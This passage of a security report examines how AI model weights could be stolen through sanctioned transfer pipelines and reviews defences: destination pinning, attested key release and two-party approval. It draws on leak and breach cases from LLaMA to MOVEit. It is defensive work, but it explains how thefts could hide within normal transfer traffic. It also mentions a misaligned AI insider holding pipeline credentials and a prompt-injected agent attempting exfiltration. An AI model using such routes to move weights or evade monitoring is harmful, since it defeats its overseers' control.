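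Tymshare first tried letting the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Meanwhile the rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Every new permission created security problems in programs that had been safe, and every new restriction broke legitimate programs. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would have passed the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but would have had none for the billing file and so could not have pointed the compiler at it. In a transfer service built this way, the requester would have to supply permission both to read the weights and to send them to the chosen destination.

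Bulk transfers already have this problem. According to AWS's *The confused deputy problem*, when one cloud service acts on a customer's data, the customer's policy authorizes the service but not the person who configured it. The manual for DataSync, AWS's service for moving large amounts of data, covers this in *Cross-service confused deputy prevention*. It recommends limiting the permission to one named location. However, an administrator who is setting up a new storage location doesn't know its identifier yet, so the manual suggests a wildcard that covers every location in the same account and region. The wildcard keeps other customers out, but not someone who already has access to the account. If the administrator forgets to narrow it later, the permission stays wider than necessary.

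A skeptic could answer that an attacker who can command the pipeline probably has other ways to take the weights, such as reading them directly if they fully control the enclave. But the attacker would still have to get the weights out, and the egress limit applies to every other network route. The attacker could instead run the model inside the data center, which Greenblatt considered a serious problem but "considerably less bad than full exfiltration".

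The skeptic's point is stronger when attackers can also bribe a technician or steal a disk. The exempt route is then one of several fast ways out, and closing it would help only if the developer closed the others too.

### One extra copy in forty

A developer that can't prevent a theft on the exempt route might also struggle to notice one. Anthropic's explanation of its egress controls relies partly on its security systems being able to block traffic when unusual bandwidth use points to a possible theft, but very large transfers are usual on the exempt route.

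Suppose a developer has ten sites and refreshes a 2-terabyte model at each of them four times a day. That makes 40 transfers and 80 terabytes a day, so one stolen copy adds 2.5%. If one transfer in twenty fails near the end and has to start again, an ordinary day already includes about two extra copies' worth of traffic, and a day with none or four would not be unusual. A graph of daily volume would not reveal the theft because the increase would fall within this normal variation.

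The 2.5% figure applies to a busy pipeline. For a developer that sent out ten copies a month, one extra copy would raise the monthly total by 10%. Sending compressed differences instead of full copies would also help the defender. If only one update in ten were a full copy and the others were 2% of its size, the daily total would fall to about 9.4 terabytes, and an extra full copy would add 21%.

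The usual reply to the whole argument is that exempt routes are few, so defenders can watch them much more easily than a company's general traffic. The government catalogue supports this approach. One of its controls, which Open Security Architecture lists for moderate- and high-impact systems, limits the number of outside connections an organization may have. If a company schedules 40 transfers to ten destinations, someone can check each transfer against a list and notice a forty-first transfer or an eleventh destination, whatever the transfer's size.

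This reply is mostly right, as long as the list doesn't come from a system the attacker controls. If the control plane both starts the transfers and writes the record of what should be sent, an attacker who takes it over can make the record match the transfers. For the ordinary route, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues assume that a secure log records every message and that nobody can alter it without leaving a trace. The exempt route needs a record at least that good, and someone has to check it promptly, because an end-of-day check would find a stolen copy hours after it left.

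The conclusion that the weakest exempt route is the easiest way out is therefore too strong as a general rule. It holds when a route's destination is set in software and the only record of transfers comes from the route's own control plane. A private line between two well-guarded sites, with the keys and the transfer list under separate control, could be harder to steal through than the ordinary route. A developer with several exempt routes still has to worry about the least secure one, since an attacker can choose which to use.

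### Which attackers it fits

An outsider has to break in, find the pipeline and get access to an account that can run it, and the defender has a chance to notice at each step. The argument still matters for outsiders, because the egress limit is meant to delay even those who have already compromised many other systems, and a poorly guarded exempt route would remove that delay.

A compromised supplier fits the argument better. If an outside company's software runs the transfers, it has the pipeline's permissions as soon as the developer installs it, and any theft would look like the developer's own tool at work. Anthropic lists attacks on software libraries, development tools and cloud providers among the main threats it considered. However, the attacker has to write code that works inside an environment they may never have seen.

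The argument fits insiders best, especially the people who run the transfers, since they need almost no time to gain control. Anthropic's 2025 protections did not cover some insiders, including anyone who could request temporary access to systems that process model weights. It is less clear whether the protections covered an engineer who can start transfers but never handles the weights. They were meant to stop that engineer if a control plane doesn't count as a system that processes weights. A misaligned AI system that held the pipeline's credentials would also be an insider. Thiergart and colleagues already count such models as a distinct form of insider threat, though their first draft has no measures specific to them.

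## Thefts and leaks through sanctioned channels

At least twice, an AI developer has deliberately sent its model weights to outsiders and the weights have then been posted online. But no public report up to early December 2026 describes a thief taking a company's secret weights by misusing its deployment, backup or replication pipeline. In the closest case, intruders breached a hosting company in October 2026 and reached customers' unfinished models. Thefts of other kinds of data through backups, file-transfer products and software integrations are much better documented.

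### LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights under a noncommercial license to academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society, and said it would decide on each applicant separately (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023).

The weights were public within about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the leak to March 3, when someone posted a torrent (a way to download a file from other users instead of a central server) on the forum 4chan. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone also asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page.

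Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. The simplest explanation is that an approved researcher passed the files on, but Meta also told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", so an impostor may have gotten approval. Either way, Meta's distribution system probably sent the files to someone on its approved list, as designed.

Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice on March 20 about a project that helped people download the models, and GitHub applied it to all 403 copies of the project. The notice didn't affect the torrent, which had been circulating for 17 days. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta stood by its approach of sharing models with researchers.

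In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta "should have known" the model would spread. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering them the model through an online service or in a restricted environment run by Meta. Either would probably have prevented the leak, because the researchers would never have had the files. Checking the destination of each transfer would not have helped, since the destinations were approved.

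### Miqu

In late January 2024, an account called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Testers soon noticed that it performed unusually well, coming close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. A few days later, Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model. He said "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it, VentureBeat reported.

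Mistral had sent the model to a few chosen customers so they could start work quickly, and Mensch said it had distributed the model "quite openly". The employee therefore seems to have misused the customer's access. Mistral didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the files, and Mensch joked in a comment there that the poster "might consider attribution".

The leaked copy was quantized, meaning each weight was stored in fewer bits. At four bits each, 70 billion weights total about 35 gigabytes, which would take under ten hours to copy even at the earlier example's rate of 1 megabyte per second. The leaked model's quality supports RAND's warning that a thief doesn't need the full-size file.

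The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a file came from. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. Giving each customer a different watermark would help a developer trace a leak and might discourage some employees from leaking the weights. To prevent the leak, Mistral would have had to keep the weights on its own servers or on machines from which the customer's staff could not copy them.

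Both leaks were discovered because the leakers wanted other people to have the models. If the researcher or employee had secretly sold a copy instead, Meta and Mistral might still not know about the theft.

### Unfinished models at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs models for other companies, including Cursor, and handled part of the Cursor training described earlier. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, on October 9, it reported no sign that the intruders had reached account or model data (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*).

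In a second intrusion, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and on October 24 they used it to reach those machines and run their own job (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). 杨 writes that Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day.

Fireworks updated its account on November 9. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. A Taiwanese report, 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026), also lists incomplete model weights among the data the intruders accessed. Fireworks therefore took about a month to confirm publicly that the intruders had reached customers' models.

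This is the strongest public evidence that outsiders have reached private weights by using a company's own credentials. But the public accounts don't explain how the intruders reached the model files or whether they copied any of them in full, so it isn't a clear case of a thief using a transfer pipeline. The weights may not have been the target. Fireworks linked the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it. Greig cites Google researchers who had seen LLMjacking cause more than $100,000 of fraudulent charges in a day.

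The breach also spread through access that customers had given Fireworks. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's license data there without triggering Uber's alerts. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket that held records of work done by Cursor's coding assistant. The attacker used passwords or keys found in some of those records to tamper with a software extension that Cursor distributed.

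David recommends limiting what each key can open and which networks it works from. That would probably have stopped the attackers at Uber and Cursor, unless they were working from inside Fireworks' own network. The same advice applies to weights, since Cursor also sent its training updates through a shared bucket. An attacker with a key to such a bucket could download its contents without further permission.

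Fireworks replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and closed some network paths. On some services, it also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, according to 杨.

### What the missing cases prove

The lack of a confirmed pipeline theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to alert the victim. A company that does notice may prefer to keep quiet, and a government that stole weights would have strong reason to.

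If each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that none of five thefts was public would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Even with a 30% chance each, it would be about 17%. The 10% and 30% figures are invented, but the true chance of a theft becoming public may well be low, since Fireworks at first saw no sign that anyone had touched its customers' models.

Thieves may also have had easier options. Egress limits are recent, and a thief who can use an ordinary connection doesn't need an exempt one. Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Those answers leave through the sanctioned channel that serves customers. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn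 of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

One recent incident does involve a deployed model, though nobody stole any weights. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an intruder replaced the weights of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, hosted by the AI company Prime Intellect, with a modified copy that refused almost nothing. Customers who requested the model got this copy for 53 hours. It scored the same as the original on tests of ability, so those tests would not have exposed the swap. Comparing the hash (a short fingerprint calculated from a file) of the loaded weights with the expected hash should have exposed it, if the check ran on a system outside the intruder's control. Permission to choose which weights a server loads doesn't necessarily include permission to send weights elsewhere, but one control plane may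 well handle both.

### LastPass and its backups

LastPass sells a password manager, which stores customers' passwords in encrypted "vaults". It kept backups of the vaults in cloud storage, separate from its production systems, for disaster recovery.

LastPass reported in March 2023 that only four of its engineers had access to the keys for the backups involved in its 2022 breach. The attacker broke into one engineer's home computer, captured the password to the engineer's LastPass vault, and found the keys there. The attacker could then read the backups with that engineer's access.

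The attacker was active in LastPass's cloud storage between August 12 and October 26, 2022. Logging was on, but the credentials were valid, so investigators at first had trouble telling the attacker's activity from the engineer's normal work. Amazon's monitoring service raised an alert when the attacker tried an action the account wasn't allowed to take. The theft might have gone on longer if the attacker had only read the backups. LastPass told customers in late December that the attacker had copied their vaults. Britain's data-protection regulator later estimated that the breach affected up to 1.6 million people there.

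LastPass could have stopped the theft by making the keys work only from its own recovery systems, or by requiring a second person to approve reading a full backup. Restoring from backup is rare enough that neither control would have caused much delay.

Encryption only partly limited the damage. The passwords in the vaults were encrypted with keys derived from each customer's master password, which LastPass did not keep. But website addresses were not encrypted, and a thief with a copy of the vaults can keep guessing weak master passwords indefinitely. Encrypting a backup of an AI model's weights would similarly give a developer little protection if one engineer's account could reach both the backup and the key.

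### MOVEit and Cleo

Many organizations send large files to partners through dedicated products such as Progress Software's MOVEit Transfer. A payroll company, for instance, uploads a file to a MOVEit server, and its client logs in and downloads it.

In May 2023, the criminal group Clop began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the file-transfer software MOVEit that let outsiders send commands to its database without logging in. According to a joint advisory from the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, the group then installed a program on the servers to find and download files. MOVEit encrypted its stored files but had to be able to decrypt them for delivery. The intruders could therefore read them by making the software misuse its own access, a version of the confused deputy problem.

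The thefts began around May 27, during a US holiday weekend. Progress learned of the problem from a customer's support call the next evening and released a fix on May 31, but the security company Mandiant found that in some cases the thieves had taken data within minutes of getting in. The attack eventually affected more than 2,700 organizations and some 95 million people, according to the security company Emsisoft. Many victims had never used MOVEit themselves. The BBC and British Airways, for example, lost staff data because their payroll supplier, Zellis, used it.

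No fix existed yet for customers to install, and an egress limit would not have suited a product meant for sending out large files. Senders could have encrypted each file so that only the intended recipient could open it, leaving the thieves with unreadable data. Deleting files soon after recipients collected them would have reduced the loss, because the thieves could take only what was still on the server.

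Clop did much the same in December 2024 with Cleo's file-transfer products. This time a fix had been available since October, but it was incomplete, and the security company Huntress found that attackers were getting into servers that had it installed. Clop later listed more than 60 companies that it accused of ignoring its demands. Here too, encrypting files for their recipients would have protected them better than relying on the transfer server.

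### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chatbot for company websites, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. It needed access to customers' records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Each company that connected the two gave Drift a token, a digital key that lets one program use another without a password.

An attacker stole the tokens from Salesloft and used them between August 8 and 18, 2025 to export records from Salesforce. Google's threat researchers estimated that this potentially affected more than 700 organizations. The requests appeared to Salesforce to come from an integration that each customer had approved.

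Cloudflare published a detailed account of its own case. The attacker explored its Salesforce data for several days, then exported the text of its customer support cases in about three minutes on August 17. Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on August 23. It then searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own access tokens, and replaced them all.

Okta, which sells login services, had also connected Drift to Salesforce, and it reported that an attacker had tried to use its token too. The attempt failed because Okta accepted the token only from approved network addresses. The attacker had a valid token in both cases, so this ordinary setting accounts for the different outcome.

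### Copies sent to another account

MITRE ATT&CK technique T1537, which covers copying data to another account on the same cloud, cites a case from a 2018 US indictment of Russian military intelligence officers. According to the indictment, the officers broke into the Democratic National Committee's cloud systems in September 2016, made snapshots of them using the provider's backup feature, and moved the snapshots to accounts they had opened with the same provider.

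According to special counsel Robert Mueller's report, the officers stole about 300 gigabytes, which would take three and a half days to transfer at 1 megabyte per second. They didn't need to send the data through the committee's own internet connection, so a cap on that connection would not have slowed them. A rule against sharing snapshots with outside accounts would have blocked this method, although intruders who also controlled the settings might have been able to turn the rule off.

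### How far the analogy carries

A MOVEit server might hold thousands of unrelated files for hundreds of recipients, and Drift read customer records all day in normal use, so legitimate traffic for either would have been hard to define in advance. A developer's weights are one large object with a known size and hash, and they should go to few places, so checking each transfer against a list is practical and misuse should be easier to spot.

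This advantage shrinks as the number of versions grows. A training run produces many checkpoints, and a thief can quantize a model or split it into pieces before sending it, so neither the size nor the hash matches the original. A hosting company is in a harder position. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers and has to tell each one's legitimate transfers from theft without necessarily knowing the customer's plans. Its position is probably more like a file-transfer provider's than like that of a developer guarding one model.

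Detecting a theft late also helps a model developer less than it helped Cloudflare, which could still make its 104 stolen tokens useless six days after the export by replacing them. A developer that discovers a stolen model that late can close the route and look for the thief, but it cannot make the stolen weights stop working.

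## Destination pinning

Destination pinning restricts an exempt route so that data sent on it can reach, or be read by, only the recipients the developer has named. Because a developer can't recall stolen weights, it helps to keep a diverted transfer from reaching the thief. As with the private line between two data centers, an attacker who takes over the transfer service can still order an extra copy, but has to get it past the receiving site's egress limit.

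An egress limit caps how much data may leave, whatever its destination, while a destination pin allows any amount to a few listed places and none to anywhere else. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce the separate entry for information flow in the government control catalogue behind the SL5 standard. That entry covers where information can travel rather than who may access it, so a pin applies even to an engineer who is authorized to read the weights. A pin also limits the harm from a confused deputy, since an employee who gets the transfer service to misuse its authority can only send the weights to the listed places.

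Published advice on protecting weights focuses on access. RAND's checklist includes restricting who can transfer weights, encrypting them and isolating the systems that store them, but it doesn't include limiting transfers to a list of permitted destinations.

Developers can pin a route by network address, by the owner of the destination account, by encryption key or by physical line. These methods run roughly from weakest to strongest, though each depends on something different.

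### Network addresses

The simplest pin is a firewall rule that lists the addresses or domain names that machines on the route may contact. In an AWS example, an attacker hijacks an AI agent by planting instructions in its input, and the agent tries to send training data to an outside server. The firewall blocks the attempt because the server's domain isn't on the list. This may be a decent pin for transfers to a data center whose addresses belong only to the developer.

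Destination pinning fails when many customers share one address, as they do in cloud storage. The sample firewall rule for Amazon's storage service in AWS's *Gateway endpoints* uses the address list of the whole service. Microsoft's equivalent can limit traffic to one region but still allows any storage account there, according to Microsoft's *Virtual network service endpoint policies for Azure Storage*.

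Filtering by domain name doesn't help either. The security firm Praetorian describes a Google Cloud customer that sent all outgoing traffic through a proxy and denied general internet access. The customer's software had to write to storage buckets (the cloud's file containers), so the proxy allowed Google's storage domain. Every Google Cloud customer's buckets use that domain, so an intruder could have copied the data to their own bucket.

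### Accounts and organizations

The large cloud providers therefore also offer rules based on who owns the destination. AWS calls its version a data perimeter. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* describes its aim as letting only trusted identities reach trusted resources from expected networks.

A guide that AWS updated in September 2025 gives the full text of a rule that allows access only to the developer's own buckets. The rule denies the developer's accounts every action on any resource the developer's organization doesn't own, including buckets whose owner belongs to no organization. The guide gives the example of an employee who sets up a bucket in a personal AWS account and lets their work login upload to it. The bucket's own permissions wouldn't stop the upload, since the employee wrote them, but the organization's rule would.

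That rule applies to the developer's accounts, so it wouldn't stop someone inside the developer's network from uploading files with a personal login. AWS suggests a second rule, on the network's private connection to the storage service, that allows a request only if both the requester and the bucket belong to the organization. This rule applies only to requests that use that connection, so the developer also has to block other routes out of the network.

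Both rules suit transfers in which the sender pushes a file to a bucket. In many weight transfers, a new server or a partner instead fetches the file from the developer's bucket. The recipient is then whoever makes the request, so the pin has to restrict who can read the bucket and from which networks. AWS has conditions for both. Okta's setting, which defeated the attacker in the Drift case, was a pin of this kind. A developer that pins only its uploads could leave downloads, the more common direction, unrestricted.

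Sales through partners need exceptions, and AWS recommends that each exception name both the partner's bucket and the partner's account. If it named only the bucket and the partner later deleted that bucket, a stranger could create a new one with the same name and receive the files.

AWS calls these controls coarse-grained and says they don't replace detailed permissions. For weights, an organization-wide rule is probably too loose, because it would let the transfer service copy a model to another team's poorly guarded test bucket. The same conditions can name individual accounts, so a developer with ten sites could list only the accounts for those sites.

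Google Cloud's version, VPC Service Controls, puts a perimeter around chosen projects. A copy between two buckets succeeds if both are inside the same perimeter and fails if one is outside. The perimeter works separately from ordinary permissions, so it still blocks unauthorized networks if someone opens a bucket to the public by mistake. To let data out, an administrator can write an egress rule or build a bridge between two perimeters. Bridges work in both directions, so a developer that bridged its training and serving perimeters to send weights to serving would also give the serving side access to the training projects the bridge covered. An egress rule therefore seems the better choice.

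Google's perimeter covers only Google's own managed services, so the developer still needs an address list to control traffic to other services on the internet.

Microsoft's endpoint policies list the storage accounts that machines on a subnet (a section of a network) may reach. Without a policy, the machines can reach every account in the service. If a subnet has several policies, its machines can reach anything listed in any of them, so one loose policy overrides any stricter ones. Listing an account also allows access to its readable backup in a second region, if it has one. Microsoft offers no central log for these policies.

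All of these rules depend on the cloud provider's software to enforce them and on the people who can edit them. On Microsoft's cloud, anyone with write access to the virtual network can edit them. AWS's organization-wide rules are harder to get around because they limit what any account in the organization can do, and an account's administrator can't override that limit.

### Attested key release

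Cryptographic pinning lets the encrypted file go anywhere but controls who gets the decryption key. It relies on attestation, in which a chip provides signed, remotely verifiable proof of its identity and the software it is running. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators.

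Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a set of design principles from a security company and the AI developer, describes a system of this kind. So does NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, part of a reference design for running a model on someone else's machines. In both, the developer ships encrypted weights, and the recipient gets the key only after attestation:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key service, a system that stores keys and uses them only under set rules. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.
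2. The developer builds the program that will run the model and records its measurements, which are hashes of the program and of the system software under it.
3. The destination downloads the encrypted weights and starts the program in a trusted execution environment.
4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, a public one that locks data and a private one that unlocks it. The private key never leaves the protected memory. The hardware signs a document that contains the program's measurements and the public key.
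5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the developer's approved list.
6. If they match, the key service locks the weights' key with the public key and sends it back.
7. The program unlocks the key and decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

The signed document has to include the public key. Otherwise an attacker could present a genuine machine's document and have the key sent to a different machine. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) likewise requires the verifier to confirm that the endpoint receiving its data is the one the evidence describes.

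AWS's key service can do steps 5 and 6. It normally returns a decrypted key in readable form, but according to AWS, if the request includes an attestation document, the service encrypts the key so that only the attested machine can read it. AWS's sample policy allows decryption only if the request comes from a server with a particular role in the customer's account and the document contains two expected measurements.

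The role matters because the measurements identify the software but not who is running it. A stranger who obtained the approved software and ran it on the same type of server would get the same measurements. A well-written program would not hand over the weights, but the stranger would have a working model on a machine they controlled.

AWS first offered this for small isolated environments inside a server, then extended it to whole rented servers in September 2025 (AWS, 2025). Before then, customers could configure a server to keep their own administrators out, but they could not verify that a particular server was set up that way.

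A stricter pin specifies the individual chip. *Tessera* (2026), a design for AI chips outside data centers, gives every chip a private key that the manufacturer fuses into the hardware. The developer uses the chip's public key to encrypt the model's key and the hash of the approved program. Only that chip can decrypt them, and it releases the model's key only to a program with that hash. Thiergart and colleagues similarly want each AI chip in a Weight Enclave to prove an identity built in during manufacturing. The chips would authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the computers around them.

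Chip-level pins take more upkeep. If a site had 10,000 chips and replaced 5% of them a year, someone would have to edit the list about ten times a week. Software updates also require edits, because any change to the program changes its measurements. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the program only loads and runs models, so one well-designed version can serve many models and may rarely need to change.

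### Who holds the key

The strength of a cryptographic pin depends largely on where the key service is. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the cloud provider's own key service, in the developer's account. But an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights and the key and grant themselves permission to decrypt, all with what the paper calls "a simple policy edit". The provider can technically use the key as well.

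The developer can instead build a key service on its own machine. An attacker who controls the cloud account can't edit the service's rules, but the developer has to secure a connection over an outside network and write code to check attestation documents, which is easy to get wrong.

The key service can also run inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. This complicates bulk transfers, because a second site needs either the key or a copy of the weights encrypted for it, so someone still has to choose which sites qualify.

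Careless settings can weaken any of these. If a customer creates a key without writing a policy, AWS supplies a default that gives the whole account full access, including decryption. If a developer replaces a flawed program but leaves the old version's measurements on the approved list, an attacker could start the old version, pass attestation and use the flaw to read the weights. Developers therefore need to update the pin when they retire software, as they do when they add a site.

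For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected until the system needs to decrypt the weights. A developer that delivers a new model to ten sites once a month could do this easily. This approach would not work for reinforcement learning across sites, where new weights go out after every step.

The approach also has limits that good configuration can't fix. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that its design doesn't protect against a compromised administrator of attestation or key release, or against flaws in the program that runs the model. It also excludes physical attacks, which matter most when a partner owns the machines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that trusted execution environments offer some security but were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a tamper-resistant device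 that stores the weights, does all the computing on them, and has a minimal interface to the outside.

### Dedicated lines

A developer can also connect two sites with a private line and put an encryption device at each end. Each device encrypts everything that leaves its building so that only the device at the other end can decrypt it, and anyone who taps or reroutes the line gets unreadable data. Changing a cloud setting can't send the traffic to a third site, because the line connects only these two.

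Thiergart and colleagues require such devices on every connection between the buildings of an "SL5 Network", their term for a group of sites with no links to the outside world. Each connection needs at least two in series, from different manufacturers, following the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". The devices must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's four-level standard for encryption equipment.

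A device from a second manufacturer guards against a flaw in the first device's firmware, hardware, key management or handling of network protocols. If, for illustration, an attacker has a 5% chance of knowing a usable flaw in each device and the flaws are independent, the chance of knowing one in both is 0.25%. The flaws might not be independent, because two manufacturers can use the same software library and a single team may manage the keys for both devices.

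The total cost of these links rises with the number of sites. Each link needs four devices, two at each end. Connecting ten sites directly to each other would take 45 lines and 180 devices, while connecting nine of them to a central tenth site would take 9 lines and 36 devices. The central site could then send weights to every other site.

Devices that stop all traffic when they fail also make outages more likely. If each is out of service 0.1% of the time, a link that runs through four of them is down for about 35 hours a year. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for such devices as an open question.

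They also leave open whether long-distance connections can be secure against states, even with several encryption devices in series. The current draft prohibits direct network connections between Weight Enclaves in different buildings, so the encrypted lines carry only other traffic. A developer worried about less capable attackers could use the same design for weights, and it would probably be the strongest pin available for a network transfer.

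A line pins the weights to a building but doesn't control which machine in the building receives them, so it works best with the chip identities described above.

### Four hard cases

The table shows how well each kind of pin would work in four situations if the developer relied on that pin alone and the weights were encrypted only where the pin itself involves encryption.

| Situation | Address list | Account rule | Attested key release | Dedicated line |
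|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has a bucket at the same cloud provider | Readable copy arrives | Rule blocks the copy | Unreadable copy arrives | Line doesn't lead there |
| Attacker can edit the pin | Adds an address | Adds an account | Approves a new recipient | Needs a new line or changes to the devices |
| Attacker controls the key service | No effect | No effect | Can decrypt any copy they get | No effect, if the devices' keys are separate |
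| Attacker already controls a named destination | Readable copy arrives | Readable copy arrives | Depends on what they control there | Readable copy arrives |

Copying weights to an attacker's cloud storage bucket is the method MITRE catalogues as T1537, and rules on which accounts can receive data are the natural defense. With attested key release, the attacker gets only an encrypted file. That is much better than losing readable weights, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later", where a thief stores the file until the key leaks or the encryption becomes breakable. A dedicated line works well only if the sending machines have no other fast connection. A pin covers only its own route, so an attacker could still send the weights over an unpinned cloud connection.

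An attacker can defeat pinning by adding a destination to the approved list. The addition doesn't disrupt legitimate transfers, as a mistaken removal would, so it may go unnoticed until the next review. Developers therefore need an alert for every addition. A dedicated line is harder to add unnoticed because it takes visible physical work, although an attacker who can manage the encryption devices remotely may be able to avoid that work.

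The best reason to combine pins is that an attacker who compromises the key service can decrypt the weights but still needs the encrypted file, and an account rule or a dedicated line can prevent them from getting it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow developers to keep the encrypted file in less secure storage, on the assumption that nobody can read it without the key. That is reasonable until the key service is compromised, and then that storage is the only protection left. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against using one key for too many copies of a model. If each destination has its own key, a leaked key opens only the files encrypted for that site, and the developer can retire it without interrupting the others.

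Most pins offer no protection when the attacker controls a named destination, because the transfer goes where the developer intended. Fireworks AI was a legitimate destination for its customers' models, so a customer's pin to Fireworks would still have allowed transfers there throughout the October 2026 intrusions.

Attested key release can still help, depending on what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls the host machine, its storage and its network gets only encrypted files and can, at worst, shut the service down. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the approved program can read the decrypted weights in protected memory. The sender can't detect this, because the program's measurements were correct when it started.

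### What an attacker still has to control

When transfers are pinned, their security depends on the destinations and on who can edit the pin. A pin adds to the time an attacker needs to gain control of the route, but it doesn't slow the copying. If the account that starts transfers can also edit the list of destinations, the attacker needs a few more minutes. If another team edits the list from a separate system, the attacker has to break in a second time, which gives the defender a second chance to notice.

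NVIDIA's division of responsibilities is a useful model. The company that runs the machines can launch the service but never holds the model's keys. The authority that releases the keys enforces the policy and, by default, has no administrator access to the machines. A developer could divide its own staff in the same way, so that no one can both approve recipients and run transfers.

A short list of destinations is easier to defend than a long one, just as fewer copies of the weights are easier to guard. Each listed site also needs its own egress limit. Otherwise, an attacker who controls one can wait for the next delivery and exfiltrate the weights at full speed.

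## Approval gating

Destination pinning does not determine when to send the weights or which destinations belong on the list. Approval gating requires one or more separate authorizations before a transfer, or a change to the transfer rules, takes effect. The most common form is two-party authorization, in which no single person or account can approve an action alone.

### Access, transfers and rules

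A developer can gate a person's access to the weights, a single transfer, or a change to the transfer rules.

An access gate requires engineers to get permission before handling the weights. It doesn't affect an account that can start transfers without opening a file, such as one that runs the control plane in software like ModelExpress.

A transfer gate does cover that account, because it requires permission to send a specific model to a specific destination. An administrator may still be able to bypass the gate by editing its rules, for example by exempting a new destination from approval.

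Requiring approval for rule changes stops an administrator from adding a destination on their own. It adds little work, since a developer might add a site only a few times a year. On a pinned route, this is probably the gate to build first, because adding a destination is the simplest way to defeat the pin.

### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic described its two-party control and its egress limit in the same May 2025 report. An employee who needs access to model weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

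The permission's expiry may matter as much as the second person's approval. If an engineer needs the weights for four hours a month, a stolen account can reach them for all 720 hours with permanent access, but for only four with an expiring permission. Anthropic also says that short permissions leave its security team with less to monitor.

Anthropic's description of this gate covers employees and doesn't explain how the company gates automated pipelines, such as training software that sends out new weights after every step. Its later documents don't settle the question. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says that a second employee must approve requests for model weights "and other sensitive resources", but part of the entry is redacted. According to rud.is, the August 2026 report still lists two-party approval among ten controls, and Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without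 identifying which six. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on October 19, 2026, includes a plan to broadly harden its systems against weight theft by July 2027 but doesn't mention approvals for automated transfers. The company may well have such a gate and keep it confidential for security reasons.

Anthropic's 2025 rules for changing code come closer to requiring approval for changes to transfer rules. In repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, some changes need additional reviews, engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and named teams own the critical parts. If a developer kept its list of approved transfer destinations in such a repository, nobody could quietly add a site. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

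### Government rules

The US government's catalogue of security controls includes dual authorization, AC-3(2), which requires two authorized people to approve whatever privileged actions the organization lists. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that AI companies applying it emphasize operations on protected models and on the keys that protect them. They say at least one of the two people approving any operation on weights must be a "custodian", someone with the highest of five clearance levels. They consider this particularly important because private companies can't vet their staff thoroughly enough to rule out sophisticated spies.

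The catalogue also advises organizations to consider rotating approvers to make collusion harder, and to weigh the risk of requiring two approvers when safety depends on an immediate response.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) similarly require a "trustworthy source" to review, authorize and digitally sign data before it leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. The chief information security officer decides which sources qualify, and the September 2026 text allows "people and systems". That is a useful precedent for weight pipelines because it lets a machine approve an export if a named official has verified the machine.

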